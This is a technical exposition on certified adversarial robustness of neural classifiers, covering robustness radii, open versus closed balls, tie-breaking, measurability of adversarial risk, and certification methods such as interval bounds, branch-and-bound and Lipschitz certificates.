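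The answer to "Is the prediction constant on this set?" can change when the set is enlarged even slightly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts one class on [−1, 0] and another on (0, 1]. Its prediction is constant on the closed interval [−1, 0], but any enlargement includes inputs from the other class. The tightest robust approximation of this classifier returns both classes at 0. They prove that any robust approximation of a non-constant classifier on a box must return more than one class at some inputs, because a continuous classifier on a box always predicts the same class.

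The argument for ignoring the difference between open and closed balls relies on inputs being able to vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Distinct pixel values in 8-bit images differ by at least 1/255, and in a space with such gaps every set is already closed. For these images the surface of the ball matters, because the open infinity-norm ball of radius 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to seven brightness steps, while the closed ball allows eight.

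## The robust region of a network and the distance to its boundary

Whether a robust ball may include its surface depends on the robustness radius of its centre. The main properties of this radius follow from two facts: the scores are continuous, and a continuous function attains a minimum on a nonempty compact set.

### Strict decision regions

For any class c and any input x, let m_c(x) = F_c(x) − max_{j≠c} F_j(x) be the margin of class c at x. The strict decision region D_c is the set of inputs where m_c is positive, so that c scores strictly higher than every other class.

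D_c is open because m_c is continuous and therefore stays positive near any point where it is positive. The complement of D_c, where m_c ≤ 0, is therefore closed, so it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its points.

*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) uses the scores instead. Suppose one score exceeds all others by at least ε. Lowering it by a and raising another by b narrows the gap between them by a + b, which is at most the l1 norm of the change in the scores. A change with an l1 norm below ε therefore cannot alter which score is highest.

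The strict regions of different classes don't overlap. At every input outside these regions, two or more classes tie for the largest score. These inputs form a closed set, which *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines as the decision boundary. A tie between two lower-scoring classes doesn't put an input on the boundary, because it doesn't affect the prediction.

### The nearest failure

If c is the prediction at x and x lies in D_c, the robustness radius of x is its distance to the complement of D_c:

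R(x) = min { ‖z − x‖ : m_c(z) ≤ 0 }.

At a tie, R(x) = 0. If the complement is empty, as for a network that always predicts "cat", R(x) is infinite. A certified radius can be far smaller than R(x). *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* constructs a classifier that makes the same prediction everywhere, but the paper's theorem certifies only a radius τ at one input, and τ can be arbitrarily close to zero.

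The formula contains a minimum, so we must prove that a nearest point exists. Let s be the distance from x to some point of the complement. The part of the complement within distance s of x is non-empty, and it is compact because it is closed and bounded. The distance to x is continuous, so it has a smallest value on this part. All other points of the complement are further than s from x, so this value is the minimum over the whole complement.

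The margin is zero at a nearest point z* outside D_c. All earlier points on the segment from x to z* are closer to x than z* is, so they lie in D_c and have a positive margin. By continuity, the margin at z* cannot be negative, and it cannot be positive because z* is outside D_c. The first failure that a growing ball around x reaches is therefore a tie on the boundary of D_c. The argument also works if inputs must stay in the pixel range [0,1]^d, which is closed and contains the segment. It fails for 8-bit images, where the nearest failing image may have a negative margin because no image lies in between.

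In the l2 norm, the shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle wherever the boundary is smooth. Bell and colleagues measured the angles at which straight paths cross the boundary. Paths from a test image to an adversarial example tended to cross closer to a right angle than paths between two test images did, but both usually crossed obliquely.

R(x) depends only on the nearest failure, so a very thin spike of another class can make it small. Bell and colleagues propose a softer measure called persistence, which is the largest standard deviation of Gaussian noise up to which at least 70% of the noisy copies of an input keep its class. For the image classifier VGG-16, persistence averaged 0.0146 for photographs of goldfinches and 0.0011 for adversarial versions of them. The order was reversed for some very simple digit classifiers, where an attack had to change the image so much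 that the result was often more stable than the original. Persistence is not a certificate, since up to 30% of the noisy copies may get another class.

### How the radius changes when the input moves

Moving an input by some distance changes its robustness radius by at most that distance:

|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖.

Suppose first that x and y have the same predicted class, and let z be a nearest failure to y. Then z is also a failure for x, so

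R(x) ≤ ‖x − z‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖y − z‖ = ‖x − y‖ + R(y).

Exchanging x and y gives the other half of the inequality. If the predicted classes differ, the open balls of radius R(x) around x and R(y) around y lie in different strict regions, so they cannot overlap. Hence R(x) + R(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖, which is a stronger bound. If y is a tie, it is a failure for x, so R(x) ≤ ‖x − y‖.

For example, if an input has radius 0.5, every input within 0.2 of it has a radius of at least 0.3. This bound can't be improved in general, because moving straight towards the nearest failure reduces the radius by exactly the distance moved. Brau and colleagues express this for the l2 norm by noting that the gradient of the distance to the boundary has length 1 almost everywhere.

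### Which balls are robust

For an input x with predicted class c and any ε > 0:

- The open ball of radius ε around x lies in D_c exactly when R(x) ≥ ε.
- The closed ball of radius ε around x lies in D_c exactly when R(x) > ε.

The open ball fails to lie in D_c when some point of the complement is at distance less than ε from x, which means that R(x) < ε. The closed ball fails when some point of the complement is at distance at most ε, which means that R(x) ≤ ε. If R(x) = ε, the closed ball fails because a nearest point of the complement exists and lies on the ball's surface. The criterion for the closed ball therefore relies on the existence of a nearest point, while the criterion for the open ball would hold even if R(x) were an infimum that no point attained.

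For the earlier margin 1 − 3x_1 − 4x_2, the robustness radius at the origin is 0.2 in the l2 norm. The open ball of radius 0.2 is robust, but the closed ball is not, because it contains the point (0.12, 0.16), where the margin is zero.

R is continuous, so for a fixed ε the centres of robust closed balls, where R(x) > ε, form an open set, and the centres of robust open balls, where R(x) ≥ ε, form a closed set. Suppose a class wins strictly on the interval (0, 3) and nowhere else, and let ε = 1. Within this class, the centres of robust closed balls are (1, 2), and those of robust open balls are [1, 2]. If the class wins only on (0, 2), the point 1 is the centre of a robust open ball of radius 1, but the class has no robust closed ball of that radius.

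### Tie-breaking rules

A program must return some class even at a tie. A common rule is to return the tied class with the lowest index. The set of inputs that receive a given class then differs from its strict region, as this example with one input and three classes shows:

| Class | Score | Strict region | Region under the rule | Type under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −x | x < 0 | x ≤ 0 | closed |
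| 2 | 0 | 0 < x < 1 | 0 < x ≤ 1 | neither open nor closed |
| 3 | x − 1 | x > 1 | x > 1 | open |

Under this rule, the first class always has a closed region because it wins every tie, and the last class always has an open region because it loses every tie. A class in the middle wins some ties and loses others, so its region can be neither closed nor open.

The inputs 0.2 and 0.8 both belong to class 2 and both have robustness radius 0.2. The closed ball of radius 0.2 around 0.8 is [0.6, 1], and the program returns class 2 throughout it. The ball around 0.2 is [0, 0.4], and at 0 the program returns class 1. Numbering the classes in the opposite order would make the ball around 0.8 fail and the ball around 0.2 robust, without changing any score. Counting every tie as a failure avoids this dependence on the numbering.

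The prediction need not change at a tie. For example, if the score of class 1 exceeds that of class 2 by x², the classes tie only at x = 0. A tie-breaking rule that favours class 1 then gives the same prediction everywhere, even though the robustness radius at x = 1 is 1. For any tie-breaking rule, the distance from x to the nearest input with a different prediction is at least R(x), so a guarantee based on R(x) remains valid.

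### Ties that fill a region

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) describes the boundary between two classes as a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. In a ReLU network it can be thicker than that. Take the scores ReLU(x − 1) for class 1 and ReLU(−x − 1) for class 2. Their difference,

ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1),

equals x + 1 below −1, zero on the whole interval [−1, 1], and x − 1 above 1. Class 1 wins strictly only above 1 and class 2 only below −1.

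Bell and colleagues give two definitions of the decision boundary that they call equivalent. The two usually agree, but they give different answers here. Under the first, an input is off the boundary if the prediction is constant on all small enough balls around it. Under the second, the boundary consists of the inputs where the largest class probabilities are equal. These probabilities are equal at 0, so 0 is on the boundary under the second definition. But if all ties go to class 1, the prediction is constant near 0, so 0 is off the boundary under the first.

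Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) explain in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* why such ties are exceptional. If the difference between two scores varies on one of the network's affine pieces, it can be zero only on a flat slice of that piece. A thick set of ties therefore requires the difference to be zero throughout a full-dimensional piece. The network has finitely many pieces, so adding a constant b to the difference can produce thick ties for only finitely many values of b.

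In the example, b = 0 is the only such value, but increasing b by 0.2 near it can more than double the robustness radius. At x = 3, the radius is 1.9 when b = −0.1, because the tie is at 1.1. The radius is 2 when b = 0, and it rises to 4.1 when b = 0.1, because the only tie is then at −1.1.

The same thing can happen at a hidden unit. Grigsby and Lindsey describe a network with two inputs whose first layer replaces negative inputs with zero. A unit in the second layer switches along a line through the origin with negative slope. All inputs with two non-positive coordinates reach this unit as (0, 0), so the inputs that land exactly on its switching line fill a whole quadrant. They prove that almost all choices of weights and biases avoid this, but a network's design can still force classes to tie over a whole region. For example, if the last layer has no biases, all scores are zero wherever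 every unit in the last hidden layer returns zero.

### Published definitions

Papers use several definitions of robustness that differ mainly at ties:

- Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the GeoCert verifier, use the infimum of the distances to inputs with a different prediction.
- Croce and Hein use the smallest change after which another class scores at least as high as the correct one. They consider only valid inputs, and the value is 0 if the original input is already misclassified.
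- Cullen and colleagues describe certified balls with a radius strictly below the infimum.
- Brau and colleagues call ε a radius if the prediction is the same at every input within distance ε, including distance exactly ε.
- Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, define a "local robustness bound" as the radius of the largest closed ball on which the network predicts the true class.

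The next table applies these definitions to the input x = 3 in the example with thick ties, where class 1 is the correct class and every real number is a valid input.

| Definition | If ties go to class 1 | If ties go to class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan and colleagues | 4 | 2 |
| Croce and Hein | 2 | 2 |
| Cullen and colleagues | any radius below 4 | any radius below 2 |
| Brau and colleagues | any radius up to and including 4 | any radius below 2 |
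| Xiao and colleagues | 4 | does not exist |

Only Croce and Hein's value does not depend on the tie-breaking rule. For correctly classified inputs, it equals R(x) when every input is valid. The minimum that defines it exists whenever some valid input fails, because the failures form a closed set. Croce and Hein also describe it as the distance to the nearest point "classified differently", but this is not quite equivalent, because if ties go to class 1, the nearest failure, x = 1, still has the original prediction.

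The infimum of the distances to inputs with a different prediction is always defined, but the prediction may not change at exactly that distance. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* instead uses the smallest change that alters the prediction, which may not exist. If ties go to class 1, inputs just below −1 have a different prediction and their distances from 3 come arbitrarily close to 4, but none is exactly 4 away. If ties go to class 2, the largest robust closed ball in Xiao and colleagues' definition does not exist, because every closed ball with a radius below 2 is robust but the one of radius 2 is not.

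The definitions disagree more when ties are thick. If there are inputs arbitrarily close to the nearest tie where another class strictly wins, the infimum equals R(x) under every tie-breaking rule, and the definitions differ only on whether a ball of exactly that radius counts as robust. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) excludes that ball by requiring positive margins throughout the closed ball of radius ε, which is equivalent to R(x) > ε.

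### A certificate at exactly its radius

Brau and colleagues state their main certificate for the closed ball. If the score function has Lipschitz constant L in the lp norm, they conclude that the prediction stays the same for every change δ with

‖δ‖_p ≤ C(x) = m(x) / (2^(1/q) L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

A linear classifier with two classes shows that this can fail when ‖δ‖_p equals C(x). Let the scores be u·x and −u·x, where u has l2 length 1, and use the l2 norm. At an input with u·x = a > 0, the margin is 2a. Moving the input by δ changes the two scores by u·δ and −u·δ, so the l2 norm of the change is √2 |u·δ|. This is at most √2 ‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along u, so L = √2. Since 2^(1/q) is also √2, the certificate gives

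C(x) = 2a / (√2 · √2) = a.

The formula for the nearest point of a hyperplane in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives z = x − au as the nearest failure. This point lies at distance exactly a from x, and both scores are zero there. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (1, 0), then a = 0.6 and z = (0.64, −0.48).

The closed-ball statement is false under every tie-breaking rule. The point z − au belongs to the second class, and its certificate is also a. Since z lies on the surface of the certified ball around z − au, the statement would require the prediction at z to be both the first and the second class. The counterexample works in every lp norm if u has dual norm 1, because L is then 2^(1/p), and 2^(1/p) · 2^(1/q) = 2.

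The formula for C(x) is right, and only the equality case needs correcting. Brau and colleagues cite a proof in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), which certifies the closed ball of radius ε only if 2^(1/q) Lε is strictly smaller than the margin. In that proof, a tie counts as an error. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) states the result as a lower bound, R(x) ≥ C(x), for correctly classified inputs. The bound still holds in the linear example, where both sides equal a. By the criterion for open balls, the bound certifies all changes strictly smaller than C(x). Brau and colleagues' own formula for certified accuracy also uses a strict inequality, so it is unaffected.

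As restated in *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (2021), the randomized smoothing theorem also covers only changes strictly smaller than the certified radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* shows that this radius cannot be increased for linear classifiers, because at every larger distance some change alters the prediction.

The same mistake can occur in a verifier's final comparison. MaxLin, the verifier of Xiao and colleagues, accepts a closed ball if its lower bound on the true class's score is at least as large as its upper bound on every other score. Suppose that for an input x, the true class scores 1 and the only other class scores x, and that the ball is [−1, 1]. Both bounds are 1, so MaxLin accepts the ball, although the two classes tie at x = 1. Requiring the lower bound to be strictly larger would exclude this case.

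### One connected piece

A decision region can consist of several separate pieces, and a certified ball lies in just one of them. Two inputs belong to the same connected piece of an open region if a continuous path within the region joins them. A ball is convex, so it contains the segment from its centre to any of its points. If the ball lies in D_c, these segments do too, so every point of the ball is in the same piece as the centre.

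For example, let the score of class 1 be |x|, which a ReLU network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and let the score of class 2 be 1. The network predicts class 1 below −1 and above 1. The inputs 3 and −3 have the same prediction and the same robustness radius of 2, but any ball around 3 that contains −3 also contains 0, where the network predicts class 2. A certified ball around 3 therefore can't include any input below −1, no matter how far that input is from the boundary.

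If a piece is bounded, its size also limits the radius of every ball inside it. For two classes and at least two inputs, Grigsby and Lindsey give a new proof that each strict region is empty or unbounded if no hidden layer has more units than there are inputs. For CIFAR-10 images, this condition allows up to 3,072 units in each hidden layer. If the network has a single hidden layer with one more unit than there are inputs, each region can have at most one bounded piece, except for finitely many values of b. These results concern all of R^d, so an unbounded region may still have only a small part within the valid pixel range.

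## Open or closed balls when robustness is averaged over data

For a single input, the choice between the open and the closed ball of radius ε matters only if the robustness radius is exactly ε. The robustness of a whole classifier is an average over random inputs, so the choice changes it only if the radius equals ε with positive probability. But for some classifiers, the average is undefined when the balls are closed.

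### Adversarial risk

Let X be a random input and Y its true label. The ordinary risk of a classifier is the probability that it misclassifies X. Its adversarial risk is the probability that the ball of radius ε around X contains a point that the classifier does not label Y. The true robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial risk.

For each label y, let the error set E_y contain all inputs to which the classifier gives a different label. Distance is symmetric, so the ball around x contains a point e of E_y exactly when the ball around e contains x. An attacker can therefore succeed on an input with label y exactly when it lies in the union of all balls centred in E_y. Call this union the enlargement of E_y. Then

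adversarial risk = Σ_y P(Y = y and X lies in the enlargement of E_y).

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows how the type of ball affects the enlargement of the interval (0, 1]. Open balls give (−ε, 1 + ε), and closed balls give (−ε, 1 + ε]. Some papers instead use all points at distance at most ε from the set, which gives [−ε, 1 + ε]. This includes −ε because the interval has points arbitrarily close to 0, even though every point of the interval is more than ε from −ε.

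### A case where the choice changes the risk

Suppose a classifier with one input predicts class 1 for x > 0 and class 0 for x ≤ 0. The data consist of four points. In class 1, 0.1 has probability 0.2 and 0.5 has probability 0.3. In class 0, −0.1 has probability 0.2 and −0.5 has probability 0.3. The ordinary risk is zero. For ε = 0.1, the three versions of the enlargement give three different adversarial risks:

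| Enlargement | Failure at 0.1 | Failure at −0.1 | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open balls | no | no | 0 |
| Closed balls | yes | no | 0.2 |
| All points at distance at most ε | yes | yes | 0.4 |

The closed balls around 0.1 and −0.1 both include their shared endpoint 0, where the classifier predicts class 0. This prediction is wrong for 0.1 but right for −0.1. If 0 is instead a tie and ties count as errors for both classes, closed balls give 0.4 too.

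These differences disappear if the data have a density, because a set with zero volume then has zero probability. The three enlargements differ only in points at distance exactly ε from the error set, and Pydi and Jog prove that these points have zero volume. Let e be such a point and r a small radius. Some point a of the error set is at distance less than ε + r/4 from e. If we move a distance r/2 from e towards a, the ball of radius r/4 around the new point contains only points at distance less than ε from a. Every small ball around e therefore contains a ball a quarter as wide that has no points at distance exactly ε from the error set. A set with positive volume would fill almost all of the small balls around some of its points, so the set of points at distance exactly ε has zero volume.

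A distribution over digital images has no density, because there are only finitely many such images. But if the attacker may use any real pixel values, open and closed balls give different risks only if some image is exactly ε away from an error set, which would be a coincidence for a trained network.

### Sets without a probability

No probability distribution on a circle can assign a probability to every subset and also leave that probability unchanged when the subset is rotated. The axiom of choice makes it possible to split the circle into countably infinitely many pieces that are rotated copies of one another. These pieces would all need the same probability, so their total would be zero if that probability were zero and infinite if it were positive, but the total must be 1.

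Probability theory therefore assigns probabilities only to a chosen collection of sets, called measurable. Complements and countable unions of measurable sets must also be measurable. The usual choice in R^d is the Borel sets, the smallest such collection that contains all open sets. The adversarial risk is defined only if the enlargements are measurable.

With open balls they always are, because any union of open sets is open, even if there are uncountably many of them. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, chose open balls partly for this reason. Uncountable unions of closed sets offer no such guarantee. Pydi and Jog construct a Borel set in three dimensions whose enlargement by closed l2 balls is not Borel:

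1. Some Borel subset S of the square [−ε, ε]² has a projection onto the first axis that is not Borel.
2. Bend the square into half a cylinder of radius ε around that axis by moving (x_1, x_2) to (x_1, x_2, √(ε² − x_2²)). The bent copy of S is still Borel.
3. Each point of the copy is at distance exactly ε from (x_1, 0, 0) and further from every other point of the axis.
4. The enlargement therefore meets the axis exactly in the projection of S. If the enlargement were Borel, the projection would be too.

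Open balls of radius ε around the same points do not reach the axis at all.

A network with continuous scores cannot produce such a set. If ties count as errors, every error set is closed, and so is its enlargement by closed balls. Under a tie-breaking rule, an error set may be neither open nor closed, but finitely many comparisons between scores still define it. The set where F_i > F_j, for example, is the union, over all positive whole numbers n, of the compact sets where F_i − F_j ≥ 1/n within the closed ball of radius n around the origin. The error sets are also countable unions of compact sets. Enlarging a compact set by closed balls gives another compact set, so the enlargement of an error set is a countable union of compact sets and therefore Borel.

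### Repairs for arbitrary classifiers

The problem matters for theorems about the best possible classifier, which consider every measurable way to divide the input space. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, keep the closed ball and make more sets measurable. If a set lies between two Borel sets with the same probability, one can give it that probability. A set is universally measurable if such a pair exists for every probability distribution on the Borel sets, though the pair may depend on the distribution. These sets form the universal sigma-algebra. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a universally measurable set in R^d stays universally measurable when enlarged by closed norm balls. Pydi and Jog show that the enlargement of a Borel set is also universally measurable in more general spaces.

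Pydi and Jog also consider Lebesgue-measurable sets, for which the two Borel sets only need to differ by a set of zero volume. Enlarging such a set by closed balls gives another Lebesgue-measurable set, again because the points at distance exactly ε have zero volume. Pydi and Jog state that the adversarial risk then exists for every data distribution, but this can fail when the distribution has no density. For example, let N be a subset of [0, 1] that has no well-defined length. The points (t, 0, ε) with t in N form a copy of N at height ε above the first axis. This copy has zero volume, so it is Lebesgue measurable. Its enlargement by closed l2 balls of radius ε meets the axis exactly in N. If the data are uniform on the segment from 0 to 1 on that axis, the probability of the enlargement is undefined.

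### Ordinary risk plus a perimeter

Without an attacker, the best classifier is the Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable class at each input. The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk, called the adversarial Bayes classifier, is harder to find because the prediction at one point affects the risk for every input within ε of it.

Bungert and colleagues rewrite the problem for two classes and open balls. If A is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to class 1, then

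adversarial risk = ordinary risk + ε · Per_ε(A),

where ε · Per_ε(A) is the sum of two probabilities:

- that Y = 0 and X lies outside A, at distance less than ε from A;
- that Y = 1 and X lies in A, at distance less than ε from the complement of A.

The identity holds because every misclassified input also counts towards the adversarial risk, since the ball around an input contains that input. The only other inputs that count are correctly classified ones with an error less than ε away.

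These inputs lie in two strips, one on each side of the decision boundary. Dividing the area of a thin strip by its width gives roughly its length, which is why Bungert and colleagues call Per_ε a perimeter. Per_ε weights each part of the boundary by the amount of correctly classified data nearby, so a boundary with no data nearby has a perimeter of zero. They call it nonlocal because it depends on data up to ε away from the boundary.

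For example, suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit square and the classifier correctly separates the left half from the right half. With ε = 0.01, the strip on each side of the boundary has probability 0.01, so the adversarial risk is 0.02. The perimeter is 2. A wavy boundary would usually have a larger perimeter, and here it would also misclassify some inputs.

The perimeter also depends on the attacker's norm. The formula for the distance to a hyperplane gives each strip along a flat boundary a Euclidean width of ε‖n‖_q, where n is a normal vector to the boundary with l2 length 1. For an infinity-norm attacker, the strips are therefore widest when all entries of n have the same absolute value.

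### Does an optimal robust classifier exist?

A sequence of ever better classifiers need not approach a best one, so Bungert and colleagues prove that a best one exists. They take a sequence of regions whose adversarial risks approach the infimum and represent each region by a function that is 1 inside it and 0 outside. A subsequence of these functions converges, in an averaged sense, to a function u with values between 0 and 1. They extend the risk to such functions and show that the risk of u is at most the infimum. This risk equals the average risk of the regions where u ≥ t, over thresholds t from 0 to 1. No region can have a risk below the infimum, so almost all of these regions attain it.

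This argument does not account for sets of measure zero, which an attacker can exploit, so Bungert and colleagues then adjust the region on such a set. This step relies on open balls because two open balls that overlap share a small ball of positive measure, while two closed balls may share only a single point.

*On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) extends the existence result to any number of classes. The classifiers may give each input a probability for every class instead of a single label. With two classes, there is always an optimal classifier that gives each input a single label, but with more classes there may not be one.

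The table compares the existence theorems for R^d. For Pydi and Jog, it lists only the case with densities, where the adversarial risk exists for every Lebesgue-measurable region.

| Theorem | Ball | Classes | Data | Optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | closed | 2 | at least one class has a density | universally measurable |
| Pydi and Jog | closed | 2 | both classes have densities | Lebesgue measurable |
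| Bungert and colleagues | open | 2 | a density, or finitely many points | Borel |
| García Trillos and colleagues | closed | any number | any distribution | Borel |

Awasthi and colleagues added the density condition in a correction to their original paper. They also prove that some optimal region for class 1 is a union of closed balls of radius ε. Any region can be reduced to such a union, without increasing the adversarial risk, by removing every point that lies in no closed ball of radius ε inside the region. An input of class 1 whose ball contains a removed point was already vulnerable, because its ball also contained a point outside the region. Shrinking the region cannot make an input of class 0 more vulnerable. Even with such a union, inputs within ε of the decision boundary cannot be certified at radius ε.

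The lowest possible adversarial risk can depend on whether the balls are open or closed. García Trillos and colleagues give the example of two data points from different classes, 2ε apart, each with probability 1/2. The open balls of radius ε around them do not overlap, so a classifier can label both balls correctly and have zero adversarial risk. The closed balls share the midpoint, where any label is wrong for one of the two classes, so the lowest risk is 1/2.

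They prove that such differences occur for at most countably many values of ε. For every classifier, the risk with closed balls of radius ε is at least the risk with open balls of radius ε, and at most the risk with open balls of any larger radius. The same inequalities hold for the lowest risks. The lowest risk with open balls never decreases as ε grows, so it has at most countably many jumps. Wherever it does not jump, the lowest risks with open and closed balls are equal, and every optimal classifier for closed balls is also optimal for open ones.

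For two classes of 8-bit images and the infinity norm, the open-ball and closed-ball versions can differ only at radii that are multiples of half a brightness step. The usual radius of 8/255 is one of these, but the versions can differ there only if two images of different classes are exactly 16 steps apart.

### How far robustness moves the boundary

The perimeter term can move the optimal boundary away from the Bayes classifier's. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) bound this shift for two classes and open balls in any norm. They assume that the classes have continuous densities, and that the gap between these densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. Then, within any fixed bounded part of the input space, every point in either classifier's class 1 region is within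 a constant times √ε of the other's class 1 region if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and within a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth in a sense that depends on the norm.

A rough calculation in two dimensions explains the square root. Cutting off a corner of size h shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to h, which lowers the perimeter term by about εh. It also misclassifies an area of about h², where the densities differ by about h, so the ordinary risk rises by about h³. The cut lowers the sum of the two terms as long as h³ is below εh, that is, while h is below about √ε.

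An earlier bound by two of the same researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). For ε = 8/255 and d = 3072, this factor is 0.999, so the bound was almost uninformative for images. The exponent of ε in the new bounds does not depend on d, although the constants do.

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training data, but the number of examples it requires grows at least as fast as ε^(−1.5d). For CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, that is more than 10^6900 examples, even without the constants. The finite-data guarantee is therefore useful only for inputs with few dimensions. Both versions also concern the best possible classifier, and a trained network may be far from it.

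## How methods certify a ball

To show that a particular trained network is robust around a particular image, one has to compute a lower bound on the network's margin or robustness radius. Theorems about the best possible classifier do not provide this bound. Verifiers can bound the values of the network's units or how fast its scores change. Randomized smoothing instead adds noise to the input and counts the predictions.

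A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to compare these approaches by hand. Its margin is

m(x) = 1 + ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(b), where a = x_1 + x_2 and b = x_1 + x_2/2.

At the origin the margin is 1. The robustness radius there is also 1 in the infinity norm, but most methods prove much less.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes, layer by layer, an interval that contains each unit's value for every input in the ball. It suits the infinity norm because an infinity-norm ball is already a product of intervals, one for each entry. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the two steps:

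- At a linear layer, the midpoints of the intervals pass through the layer like an ordinary input. The half-width of each output is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.
- At a ReLU, which never decreases, one applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

For the closed infinity-norm ball of radius r around the origin, this gives:

| Quantity | Interval |
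|---|---|
| x_1 and x_2 | [−r, r] |
| a | [−2r, 2r] |
| b | [−1.5r, 1.5r] |
| ReLU(a) | [0, 2r] |
| ReLU(b) | [0, 1.5r] |
| m | [1 − 3r, 1 + 2r] |

The lower end of the last interval is positive when r is below 1/3, so intervals certify every closed ball with a radius below 1/3.

All the intervals except the last are exact, so the bound becomes loose only when the final layer combines the two units. The lower end, 1 − 3r, comes from setting ReLU(a) to 0 and ReLU(b) to 1.5r. But b reaches 1.5r only at the corner (r, r), where a equals 2r and the margin is 1 + 2r − 3r = 1 − r. Intervals give the range of each unit but not how the units vary together. In a deep network this adds looseness at each layer, and Melis and colleagues note that the error grows with depth.

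### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep some of this information by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input instead of constants. A ReLU is already linear if its input interval lies entirely on one side of zero. If the interval runs from l < 0 to u > 0, two straight lines enclose the ReLU's graph on it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The verifier can set the slope α of the lower line to any number from 0 to 1, separately for each unit.

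In the example, a low margin requires a small ReLU(a) and a large ReLU(b), so we need a lower line for the former and an upper line for the latter. With α = 1/2, these are ReLU(a) ≥ (x_1 + x_2)/2 and ReLU(b) ≤ (x_1 + x_2/2 + 1.5r)/2. Substituting them into the margin gives

m(x) ≥ 1 + (x_1 + x_2)/2 − (x_1 + x_2/2 + 1.5r) = 1 − 1.5r − x_1/2.

The terms in x_2 cancel, which could not happen with interval bounds. The right-hand side is lowest at x_1 = r, where it equals 1 − 2r, so linear bounds certify every radius below 1/2.

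The bound depends on the slope α. With α = 0, the same calculation gives 1 − 3r, which is no better than intervals. Every slope from 1/2 to 1 gives 1 − 2r, the best bound possible with these lines. The remaining looseness comes from the upper line. At (r, −r), b and ReLU(b) are both r/2, but the upper line has the value r. The final layer doubles this difference, so the bound is lower than the true margin by r.

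Linear bounds also work for other norms, because the minimum of a linear function over an lp ball can be computed from the dual norm of its weights. For the l2 ball, the best slope is α = 3/4, and the bounds then certify every radius below about 0.68.

### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining looseness by splitting the problem into cases. It picks a ReLU whose input can have either sign and treats each sign as a separate case, in which that ReLU is exactly linear. If the lower bound on the margin is positive in a case, that case is certified; otherwise the verifier splits it again.

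One split is enough for the example:

- If b ≤ 0, then ReLU(b) = 0 and the margin is at least 1.
- If b ≥ 0, then 2 ReLU(b) = 2x_1 + x_2. Since ReLU(a) ≥ x_1 + x_2, the margin is at least 1 − x_1.

The margin over the ball of radius r is therefore at least 1 − r, which is positive for every r below 1. At (1, 0) the margin is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the robustness radius is exactly 1. The radius is the same in every lp norm, because (1, 0) has length 1 in all of them and no input with x_1 < 1 fails.

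The second case used the linear bound with slope α = 1. Interval bounds would still have given 1 − 3r, because they again combine ReLU(a) = 0 with ReLU(b) = 1.5r. Splitting on the sign of a unit therefore helps only if the bounds can use the linear formula. In a large network, the number of cases can double with every undecided ReLU, but good bounds keep the number manageable by settling many cases without further splits. De Palma reports that the leading frameworks have converged on fast linear bounds, with Lagrange multipliers to account for the extra constraints from the splits.

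### Training networks for interval bounds

Intervals are usually too wide to prove anything about an ordinarily trained image classifier. Certified training changes the network to make them narrower. It replaces each gap between the correct class's score and another class's score with the gap's lower bound from interval propagation, then computes the usual loss from these bounds. The loss is small only if the intervals nearly prove that the prediction is robust.

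The loosest bounds currently work best in training. Melis and colleagues cite the explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimize. Interval training reduces accuracy on unmodified images, so newer methods combine it with attacks. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted sum of the interval loss and the loss on an attacked image. SABR propagates intervals only over a smaller box around an attacked image. Neither training loss is a bound on the true worst-case loss, but the certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network over the whole ball.

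This check takes a lot of computing time. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image, verifying their SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 took 1,585 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 227 hours and did not change the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy.

### Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz constant L of the score function F limits how far the scores can move:

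‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖_p ≤ L ‖δ‖_p.

Let c be the predicted class and j any other class. The gap F_c − F_j multiplies one score by 1, another by −1 and the rest by 0. The vector of these multipliers has lq norm 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so Hölder's inequality shows that the gap changes by at most 2^(1/q) L ‖δ‖_p. The gap is at least m(x) to begin with, so it stays positive whenever

‖δ‖_p < m(x) / (2^(1/q) L).

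The certified set is an open ball in the norm used to measure L. The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for the l1 norm, √2 for the l2 norm and 2 for the infinity norm.

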